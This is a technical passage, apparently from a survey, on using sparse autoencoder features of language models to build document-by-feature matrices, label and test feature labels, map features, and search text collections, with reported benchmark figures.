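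Most later analysis starts from this matrix. Sorting a column finds the documents where a feature is strongest, and comparing two columns shows whether the features occur together. Comparing rows finds similar documents. Averaging a column separately for two collections shows how they differ on that feature.

For a million documents and 65,536 features, the full matrix has about 65 billion cells and takes up 262 gigabytes at four bytes per cell. Most cells are zero, so software stores only the nonzero values and their column numbers. If a typical document activates 2,000 different features, about 3% of the cells are filled and the matrix shrinks to about 16 gigabytes. Clavié and colleagues arrange the same information as an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each feature and is the structure used in ordinary search engines.

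### One pass through the reader model

*InterpEmbed*, a Python toolkit installed as interp_embed, carries out these steps. The user supplies a table with a column of text and any other columns worth keeping, such as dates, and chooses an SAE. The toolkit runs every document through the reader model and returns the documents-by-features matrix in sparse form. It saves its progress to a file, so a crash doesn't lose the completed work, and the user can later resume with the documents that failed. From the saved file, the user can also list the top documents for a feature, request a better label, or mark the tokens in a document where the feature fired. Marking the tokens matters because a high value in the matrix only indicates a passage that someone should read.

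The toolkit works with SAEs from Goodfire and from SAELens, a software library for training and loading them. Its example offers two models for reading the text, Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE on layer 19 and Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE on layer 50, and recommends the larger one for "higher quality features". The larger model has 70 billion parameters, or learned weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most single graphics chips can hold. The toolkit can also quantise the model, storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

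Jiang and colleagues compared the features of the larger reader (70B) with those of the smaller one (8B). They sampled 100 features that were active in more than 10% of the documents, had a language model relabel them, and asked an LLM judge whether each document had the property in the label. On replies from GPT-5, the 70B features agreed with the judge clearly more often than the 8B features. On biology abstracts and on the Pile, a broad mix of web pages, books and code, the two were about equal. The smaller reader might therefore be enough for surveying scientific abstracts. However, the test covered only common features, and people often survey a collection to find rare ones.

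The smaller SAE may also have more gaps. Goodfire reports in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it removed about 30% of the features from its 8B SAE and 3.5% from its 70B SAE. The removed features include dead ones, which never fire, and harmful ones, most of which concerned graphic descriptions of crime. The 3.5% removed from the 70B SAE is too small to account for all the missing labels in the Llama study, which affected about 6% of the dictionary.

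Long documents are a further difficulty. Jiang and colleagues ran their texts through Goodfire's online service, which accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so they analysed only texts shorter than that. Goodfire retired the service in February 2026 but had already released both SAEs for download (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). When the reader is run locally, only the model and the available memory limit the length of a text. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which sums features over earnings-call transcripts, cuts each transcript off at 20,000 tokens. Truncation lowers the measured frequency of anything that tends to come late in a document, such as a closing disclaimer. Splitting the document keeps the ending, but the reader then processes each part without the context of the rest.

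Running the documents through the reader takes the most compute. It takes less than having the same model write an answer about each document, because the model only reads, and it could stop at layer 50 of its 80. Reusing the features across comparisons saves more. In their LessWrong post, Jiang and Sun estimated that comparing three recent models with a set of others took 3.5 million tokens using features and 25.3 million using a language model that reread the replies for each comparison. The difference in price may not match the difference in tokens, since a token read by a rented 70B model and one sent to a cheap commercial model cost different amounts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still expensive compared with dense embeddings.

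### A ready-made dictionary or one made for the corpus

Researchers can apply the ready-made Llama SAE unchanged to the text they want to survey. The alternative is to turn each document into a dense embedding and train a small SAE on those embeddings, as O'Neill and colleagues did with scientific abstracts. HypotheSAEs also works this way. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes that method's steps: the SAE turns each document's embedding into a sparse list of features, a statistical model picks the features that best predict an outcome, and a language model describes those features in words.

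The second approach needs no pooling and can produce a much sparser matrix. Its SAE activates at most $K$ features per document, often fewer than a hundred, while a ready-made SAE can activate thousands over a long text because each token activates its own set.

A ready-made SAE needs no training data, so it works even on a collection of fifty letters. Its features are also already labelled, though not always well. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that when an SAE is trained on an outside corpus, the list of candidate concepts is fixed before anyone looks at the data under study. This keeps researchers from inventing categories to suit the results, but the SAE can't find a concept that its dictionary lacks. Jiang and colleagues ran into this limit when they hid ten Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection and looked for the link between the language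 and the emojis. An SAE with 16,000 features for the small model Gemma 2 2B failed, probably because none of its labels mentioned Croatian or any Slavic language. An SAE with 65,000 features for the same model recovered some of the hidden links, but with much more noise than the Llama SAE. In their search tests too, a larger dictionary helped more than enlarging the model that read the texts.

An SAE trained on the corpus itself needs enough documents to learn from. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, trained separate SAEs on Usenet posts, Reuters news stories and 46,985 scientific abstracts, varying the dictionary from 64 to 20,480 features and $K$ from 4 to 512. Training can be quick: Clavié and colleagues needed less than two hours on one GPU for an SAE with 32,768 features. Labelling takes longer. For each feature, Joh and Yu showed a language model 30 documents to obtain a label,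 then asked it about 60 others, one at a time, to check whether the label predicted where the feature fired. This takes about 125,000 calls for a dictionary of 2,048 features, so they labelled only some of their SAEs. They recommend the method for work where corpus-specific features and checked labels matter more than speed.

In Joh and Yu's tests on the Usenet posts, with 2,048 features, 721 labels passed a strict check at $K = 8$ but only 282 at $K = 32$. When they used the features to sort the posts into topics, however, the results matched the known newsgroups better at $K = 32$. More active features preserve more about each document, but a person can put fewer of them into words. Joh and Yu suggest starting with $K$ at 4 or 8 and a moderately large dictionary, then expanding if the features prove too coarse.

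In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is a sparse combination of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover more of these features, starting with the most common ones in the training data. If the theory holds, the dictionary of a small SAE trained on court judgments would contain the features most common in those judgments, whereas a general SAE's dictionary has to cover all subjects. Capturing a property that is rare in the corpus would still require a large dictionary.

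Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Directions found by principal component analysis, an older way of summarising embeddings, mostly had no match, and their overlap was 15% at most. The SAE overlaps are large for separately trained dictionaries, but they still leave many features without a match. So a researcher who trains a separate SAE on each of two collections can't compare the collections just by subtracting feature frequencies. Training one SAE on both collections avoids this problem.

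Dense embeddings may also omit details of the text before the SAE is applied. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict each Llama feature from dense embeddings of 10,000 chatbot replies. Among features of similar frequency, they could predict some well and others badly. Highly specific features and very generic ones seemed harder to predict, though their labels were about as accurate as those of other features. An SAE trained on embeddings is therefore better for finding what documents are about than for finding a passing remark or a habit of punctuation.

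A middle option is to train an SAE on embeddings once and reuse it for new collections, as Girrbach and Akata do in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025). This gives whole-document features without training a new SAE for each collection.

### The open SAEs of 2026

Few users could train a token-level SAE for a large model. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Most surveys therefore depend on SAEs that others have published. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set for three Qwen models. In the table, K stands for thousands of features.

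| Release | Reader models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | One layer each; trained on chat |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Every layer |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All model sizes |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | Every layer; 32K to 128K features |
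| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, announced June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer of the two smaller models, layers 0 to 8 of the largest; trained on educational web text |

An older release can suit a survey better than the latest one. All but one of the Qwen-Scope readers are base models, which haven't been trained further to act as assistants. He and colleagues made SAEs for assistant models but trained the SAEs on web text. For chatbot conversations, the older Goodfire SAE may still be the closest match, because it was trained on chat and uses a larger reader than any of the others. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for GPT-2 Small and other old models, which run on modest hardware but read text much less well.

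### Drawing the map

A matrix with 65,536 columns can't be plotted directly on a screen, so many tools use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to draw it as a two-dimensional map. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbors in the original high-dimensional space, then arranges the points on a plane to keep those neighbors close together. A plane has too few dimensions to preserve all the distances.

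The points on a map can be features or documents. On a map of features, the positions come from the features' learned vectors. Goodfire's map of the Llama SAE has groups of features for programming, physics, biomedical knowledge, cognitive biases and the sounds and letters of words, which is a wide range for an SAE trained only on chat. Features for formatting tokens and for stock phrases, such as a chatbot's knowledge cutoff date, appear as small islands far from the rest. Goodfire suggests that the model's unusually large activations on formatting tokens may put the matching features far from the others, or that the model and the SAE may have memorised phrases that recur in every conversation. In either case, the islands reflect how the model handles its input format rather than unusual subjects in the corpus.

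A map of this kind shows the features the dictionary can detect, so it looks the same for every collection. To show a particular collection, a researcher can color each feature by its frequency there, or by the difference in its frequency between two collections. Every feature keeps its place, so the same map can be used for dad jokes, medical abstracts and general web pages. The colors should show the share of documents in which a feature is active, because raw counts rise with the size of the collection and a feature's highest activation can depend on a single document.

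Distances on the plane require more caution to interpret. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows three features about music albums. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbors in the original space, but UMAP separated them. UMAP can also place unrelated features close together. The paper's tool therefore shows a second kind of picture, called Ball Mapper, beside the UMAP map.

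Ball Mapper takes a radius and picks features as centers until every feature lies within that radius of at least one center. Each center and the features around it form a ball, which the picture shows as a dot. A line joins two dots when their balls share a feature. Yan and colleagues shrink the radius until no ball holds more than five features, unless the user sets another limit. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a single ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border between food and animals. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where Ball Mapper showed many smaller ones.

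A line in Ball Mapper records a real overlap in the original space, at the chosen radius. Its length on the screen means nothing, and neither does the distance between two dots that no line joins. The two ends of a chain of lines may have little in common, even if each step is small. One path in the study runs this way from computer science to mathematics. On a UMAP map, close neighbors are worth checking, but the axes, the width of the gaps and the distance between far-apart clusters are mostly products of the layout. A large cluster of features shows that the dictionary has many entries on a subject, but that subject may be rare in the texts. Users can check a suspected neighbor by looking up the nearest features in the original space, which Yan and colleagues' tool highlights when someone clicks on a point.

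Even features that are truly close together may be similar in a way that is irrelevant to the research question. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", they got features about Fox News, whose nearest neighbor was a feature for wolves. The model's vectors evidently still encode something about the animal, which doesn't help someone studying news coverage.

On a map of documents, each point is a text, and users can explore the map through features. *Tour the Latent Estate*, by the developer enjalot, describes Latent Scope, an open tool that lets users process their own collections. Users can find similar texts, select a cluster or filter by an SAE feature from a single search bar. In its collection of dad jokes, one filter leaves only the jokes about "cattle and bovine animals". A feature may still be sound if the texts that pass its filter are spread all over the map. Sarcasm, for example,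 can occur in any subject, so a layout that mainly reflects subject will scatter sarcastic texts.

Features can also help explain why two documents are neighbors. In *Prism*, the blogger thesephist trained SAEs on an embedding model to find out what the model detects in a text and why two texts are closer than expected. The article's title activates features for language studies and for descriptions of data analysis, but also one labeled "Starts with letter 'P'".

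## How are features named, and how are the names tested?

A language model usually writes the label for each feature. The label is a hypothesis about when the feature fires, so researchers can test it on texts the model was not shown. Accuracy matters when labels are used to filter texts: a filter for jokes about "cattle and bovine animals" only works if the feature with that label responds to cattle.

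### From examples to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for describing features and testing the descriptions. It builds on a 2023 approach in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through the reader model and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it then prompts a language model to write a short description based on 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. To test the description, an LLM judge uses it to pick out the snippets on which the feature fires from a mixed set.

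One feature fires in snippets containing "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The labelling model described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. The judge then has to separate snippets like these from others, such as one about frozen pizzas. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The snippets are only 32 tokens long, so a feature that follows the subject of a whole page may make no sense in them.

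Jiang and colleagues also show the labelling model phrases on which the feature does not fire. They give it ten random phrases of each kind and ask what distinguishes those on which the feature fires. The non-firing phrases help rule out labels that fit every text in the collection. For example, if the collection consists entirely of customer emails, a model given only firing examples may label the feature "customer emails".

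### Precision, recall and rare features

The simplest test treats the label as a classifier. A hit is a text on which the feature fires and which the judge picks out from the label alone. A miss is a firing text that the judge passes over, and a false alarm is a silent text that the judge picks out. Three standard scores follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} \qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

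Suppose a researcher tests the label "complaint about late delivery" on 30 texts where the feature fires and 30 where it does not. A judge uses the label to predict which texts make the feature fire, and correctly picks 24 of the first group but wrongly picks 6 of the second. Precision and recall are both 24/30, so F1 is 0.8, which seems fairly good.

But in a real collection, the feature may fire in only 1% of the texts. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 texts from such a collection.

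| | Test: fires | Test: silent | Collection: fires | Collection: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says the label fits | 24 | 6 | 800 | 19,800 |
| Judge says it does not | 6 | 24 | 200 | 79,200 |

The judge now picks out 20,600 texts, and the feature fires on only 800 of them, or about 4%. Recall is still 0.8, but F1 has dropped to 0.07. A researcher who counts the texts on which the feature fires would report that 1% of customers complain about late delivery, while a judge who applies the label to every text would put the figure at 21%.

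The label may be too broad, the judge may have misread the texts, or the feature may have failed to activate on real customer complaints. Someone has to read a sample of the false alarms to find out which.

A small test can't rule the problem out either. A judge whose actual false-alarm rate is 10% would raise no false alarms on 30 silent texts about one time in 25, but fewer than 8% of the texts picked out of the collection would be true cases. For half of them to be true cases, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8%, and confirming a rate that low takes several hundred silent texts.

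### Scores based on strength and position

Precision and recall ignore how strongly a feature fires and on which word. The older method, simulation, asks the judge to predict the activation of every token from the label. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, where a bar marks an average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

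A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Paulo and colleagues introduced cheaper tests and compared several of them with human ratings of 81 labels. The costs below are their estimates for 100,000 features. The first three rows use Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 snippets per feature.

| Test | Task | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
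|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether the feature fires anywhere in a snippet | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the ones on which it fires | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the activation of each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | Compare dense embeddings of the label and the snippet | $50 | 0.32 |

A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection is closer to the task of a survey, which is to count texts. Researchers often report either result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge rates a random firing example above a random silent one, where chance is 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the feature is, so a high value doesn't rule out the 4% problem.

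Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a correlation score to decide which features to keep. They sort documents into bins by the feature's highest activation, with a separate bin for documents where it doesn't activate. A language model writes a label from ten documents spread over the bins, then uses only that label to predict the bin for each of 50 documents. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual bins, which compares rank orders instead of raw values.

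Their detector of AI-written text uses only features whose labels score above 0.7. With SAEs adapted to the kind of text being studied, this filter left the detector's F1 on unfamiliar texts at 92.2%. With ready-made SAEs, it lowered F1 from 88.9% to 80.9%. The discarded features evidently carried useful information, so a survey that drops all badly labelled features may miss real differences between texts.

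Some features get low scores because nothing simple in the text explains them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and its detection score was only 0.6. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) dispute the assumption that every feature has a meaning to name. They found that only about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models favored a coherent family of output words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". That share depends on cut-offs they chose, and a good sarcasm feature might fail the test because sarcasm has no vocabulary of its own. The result is better evidence that features differ in kind than that three quarters of them are meaningless.

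### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many labelling pipelines show the language model only a feature's top examples, the snippets where it fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling examples from the whole range of activations. They tested each label on 100 silent snippets and 100 firing ones, ten from each tenth of the range. Labels based on top examples were concise and good at rejecting silent snippets. But they missed many weaker firings and did worse as the firing got weaker, a problem that testing only on top examples would not reveal.

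Sampling more widely improved scores on average, but it can also produce a label too broad to be useful. One feature's label in the study covers nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, so it fits almost any sentence.

A more basic problem was found before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences suggested a clear but different meaning in each text collection. Questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

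The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without telling them which lists were of randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which there was no reason to expect the model to use. A convincing list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the concept they suggest.

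Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the same direction leads to different sentences in each. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to share a subject. Third, people see patterns readily; for example, one annotator found them in 56% of cases and another in 92%. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed such outliers.

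They advised testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by drawing its examples from the Pile, and found that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. It also studied only neurons tied to predicting one particular word, whose meaning is less likely to change with the subject of the text. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if its strongest firings all came from one kind of text.

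SAE features should be less prone to the BERT problem. A neuron or a random direction gives every sentence some value, so any collection has ten highest-scoring sentences, whereas a sparse feature can stay at zero throughout an unrelated collection. But when a sparse feature activates in a collection, its label may still be based on a different kind of text.

### Labels from another corpus

A published label describes the texts on which the feature fired at the time of labeling. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired, so there were no texts to base their labels on. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 1%.

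Labels can also be too narrow for a new collection. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer the same questions in different tones. One feature that marked the "organized" tone had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational content. The feature was responding to how the replies were laid out, but its label described the kind of page where it had fired before. When the researchers relabelled every feature using the Pile and chatbot conversations, searches improved in collections that resembled those two sources.

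Relabelling everything is rarely necessary. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Jacob Carlson first uses statistical tests to choose the features that matter for a question, then labels only those, using the texts under study. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a random 10% to 20% of the texts before the analysis.
2. From the rest, take the ten texts with the feature's highest activations and mark the firing tokens with strengths from 1 to 10.
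3. Ask a language model for a phrase of three to eight words, leaving out the general topic that all the texts share.
4. Give the phrase to a second model with each of the $m$ texts set aside, ask whether it applies, and compare the answers with where the feature fires.

The score is the accuracy $\hat{p}$, the share of the $m$ answers that match, with an approximate 95% confidence interval:

$$\hat{p}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{m}}$$

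In one experiment, people explained why someone had joined a campaign. Some of them had first seen a tweet implying that an article had persuaded that person. The procedure labelled one feature "references to the Washington Post as a cited source". In other collections the same feature might respond to newspapers in general, so the label is useful for this experiment but should not be applied to other collections.

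The interval matters because test sets can be very small. For a study of workplace emails, Carlson kept 138 texts for analysis and set aside a fifth of the original total, about 35 texts, for testing. With a test set of that size, an accuracy of 0.75 has an interval from roughly 0.61 to 0.89.

Accuracy also depends on how common the feature is. If a feature fires in 5% of the texts, a judge who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, so even a useless label can score well. Carlson counts a label as good if it scores above 0.75, a threshold taken from the scores of Paulo and colleagues. They tested on equal numbers of snippets where the feature fired and snippets where it didn't, so always answering "no" scores only 0.5. The same threshold is much easier to pass for a rare feature in a natural sample.

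Precision and recall would expose the empty label, and Carlson gives formulas for both but reports accuracy instead. Precision measured on the held-out texts needs no correction like the one in the 1% example, because those texts contain firing and silent cases in their natural proportions. However, a feature that fires on 5% of texts would fire on only one or two in a set of 35, too few to estimate either measure reliably.

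### Harder tests

Random texts that don't activate a feature are easy to tell apart from those that do. A judge testing the label "complaint about late delivery" against random web pages could succeed by looking for any mention of a parcel, so the label could pass even if the feature responds to all deliveries. Hard negatives are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Candidates here would include thanks for a punctual delivery, a complaint about a broken lamp and a complaint about a late train. If none of them activates the feature, the label's details are probably right. If the thank-you note does, the label should be broadened to "delivery".

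Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label. They call a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected firing examples, and moderately supported if it predicts which unseen texts make the feature fire and which do not. Stronger support requires hard negatives and a check that the label separates the feature from similar ones. The right negatives depend on the label, because a feature for a grammatical construction should still fire when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

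They also describe a test for what a 2026 paper by McCann calls descriptive collision, in which one label also fits unrelated features. A label such as "formal language" could predict the firing of dozens of features and score well for each, without distinguishing between them. Collisions can also affect counts. Carlson merges features whose ready-made labels are identical, assuming they track the same concept. If the labels collide, the merged count covers several concepts. Testing each feature's label on the texts where the others fire would reveal the collision.

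Repeating a test on fresh examples is a simpler check, and the results are worse than one might expect. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models under varying conditions. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

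Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score from one run to the next. An ICC below 0.5 counts as poor. When the researchers drew different random examples from the same corpus, the ICC for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and the ICC for simulation was slightly below zero. Rewording the labels affected the scores much less, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93 for both tests.

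The averages hid this variation because, in the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the Pile, the general web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code. A feature may reasonably score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles, but the Pile and C4 are both broad collections, and their ten best features by simulation score overlapped less than chance would predict. An average over many features can therefore describe a dictionary fairly well while the score of any one feature is mostly luck. If researchers keep only features above a cut-off, some will have passed because their examples were easy. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the wording of the labels stayed similar while the scores moved, so comparing labels from two runs won't reveal that the scores are unstable.

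### Features of a model that has learned nothing

After the finding about random directions in BERT, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a meaningful-looking SAE feature has anything to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the learned weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

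In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time. Those features scored near chance. The test can detect when a feature has no regular relation to the text, but it can't show that the relation depends on anything the model has learned.

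A random network can produce well-labelled features because each token always enters it as the same list of numbers, which an SAE can learn to recognise. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

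For a survey of text, a label such as "the word 'refund'" can be correct even if a feature from a random network could have received the same label. The feature fires on that word and its count is correct, though a word search would work as well. Before relying on a feature to detect something less obvious, such as dissatisfaction, a researcher can remove the texts containing the few words that activate it most strongly, then check whether the label still predicts where it fires in the rest.

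## How can documents be searched, clustered and sorted into topics by feature?

Once features have labels, a person can search a collection by describing a property in ordinary words, such as "the reply hedges". The search matches the description to feature labels, then ranks documents by their values in the corresponding columns of the document-by-feature matrix.

### From a query to a ranked list

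Jiang and colleagues search in three steps. They first turn the query and every feature label into dense embeddings and pick the features whose labels are closest to the query. A language model can then read this short list, drop the labels that don't fit and order the rest by relevance. Finally, each document gets a score, which is a weighted sum of its pooled activations on the chosen features:

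$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,X_{d,i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features and $X_{d,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ in document $d$. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how evenly the weights $w_i$ are spread. One common rule for weights of this kind is the softmax, where $s_i$ measures how well label $i$ matches the query:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

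In the invented documents from the pooling example, A is a short note, B is an email with one strong complaint, and C is a long transcript mostly about a delivery. Suppose the query "unhappy about a delivery" matches the complaint label at 0.8 and the delivery label at 0.7. Maximum pooling then gives the following scores.

| Temperature | Weights (complaint, delivery) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
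| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62, 0.38 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.52, 0.48 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

At temperatures near zero, the search depends on the single best-matching feature, and A ranks above C. At higher temperatures, the delivery feature also counts, and C ranks above A.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a temperature of 0.2 worked best on average, and 0.01 did badly on every dataset. Labels are imprecise and usually narrower than the query, so a good search has to combine several features. Higher temperatures worked better for chatbot replies and the Pile, probably because the SAE was trained on chat and has more good features for such text. Skipping the language model's check of the labels made the results slightly worse.

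### Six collections and their queries

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 texts from each of six sources: user prompts to chatbots, chatbot replies, reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, the Pile, biology abstracts and short stories from Reddit. For each source, they wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties of the text, such as whether a reasoning trace mentions a trap in the problem, whether an abstract reports a negative result or whether a story stays cheerful through dark events. An LLM judge decided which texts had each property.

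They compared the features with three dense embedding models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. They also instructed the Qwen model to retrieve texts with the stated property. Two further baselines had a language model write phrases that might appear in a matching text, then used the OpenAI or Google embeddings to find texts similar to those phrases. The last baseline used generated keywords with BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, which gives rare words more weight.

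The main score is average precision. For a query with a set $R$ of relevant texts,

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k\,:\,d_k\in R}\frac{\text{relevant texts among the first } k}{k}$$

where $d_k$ is the text at rank $k$. If a query has two relevant texts and the search puts them first and third, the score is $(1/1+2/3)/2$, or 0.83. The table gives the mean over all queries for the features, for the strongest baseline (OpenAI embeddings with generated phrases) and for a ranking that merges the two.

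| Collection | Embeddings with phrases | Features | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Features did clearly better on replies, reasoning traces and stories, and clearly worse on prompts. On the Pile and the abstracts, the two methods did about equally well. The merged ranking was best on all six collections except reasoning traces, where features alone did better. Merging helps because the two methods tend to rank different relevant texts near the top.

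Someone who reads only the first page of results may care more about the top ten. For replies, 76% of the top ten results were relevant when searching with features, 72% with embeddings and 84% with both. Using a language model to reorder the first 50 results of the merged search raised the share to 93% for replies but made almost no difference for reasoning traces.

These scores measure agreement with a language model that read every text, so they inherit its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also chose the temperature and the number of generated phrases based on results from these same collections. That choice helped both methods, which might do somewhat worse on a new collection.

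### Texts about a property and texts that have it

One query in the benchmark asks for replies where the model repeats itself or seems stuck in a loop. With plain OpenAI embeddings, the top result was a text about a model whose context memory "is getting corrupted", which discusses this kind of failure but doesn't show it. Adding example phrases such as "The sky is blue. The sky is blue." didn't help much, because the top result became "Grass is green."

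The feature search returned a French text that keeps repeating "de la peur et de la peur", followed by a recipe that keeps listing diced tomato and diced onion. The best-matching feature, labeled "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", fires on repetition regardless of the words. Average precision for this query was 0.532 with features and 0.129 with embeddings and phrases.

Other large gains also came from properties that a text can have without mentioning them. The score rose from 0.235 to 0.810 for prompts that mix languages and from 0.066 to 0.480 for prompts with emojis. In the Pile, it rose from 0.513 to 0.945 for texts laid out as questions and answers.

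A feature can also confuse the two kinds of text. For brief replies, the score fell from 0.657 to 0.434, and the top feature's label was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes a request for brevity rather than a brief reply. For abstracts reporting data from natural settings, the score fell from 0.493 to 0.182. The top label there contrasted artificial conditions with natural ones, so the feature may fire on laboratory studies too. The score fell most for prompts asking for a story, from 0.719 to 0.110, where the top label covered any request for creative writing.

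A search can also do poorly when the label of its top feature matches the query. The search for sexually explicit texts in the Pile scored 0.063, against 0.436 for embeddings, although its top feature was labelled "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages". Goodfire had removed harmful features from the dictionary, which may have left too few others to support that one. A user should therefore read the labels of the chosen features and a few of the texts they return before trusting a ranking.

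### Matching the query's own features

Another way to search is to run the query through the SAE as well, and rank documents by how closely their features match the query's. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does this for medical questions. It turns questions and documents into dense embeddings, converts each embedding into a sparse list of features and ranks documents by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{z}_q,\mathbf{z}_d)=\frac{\sum_i z_{q,i}\,z_{d,i}}{\|\mathbf{z}_q\|\,\|\mathbf{z}_d\|}$$

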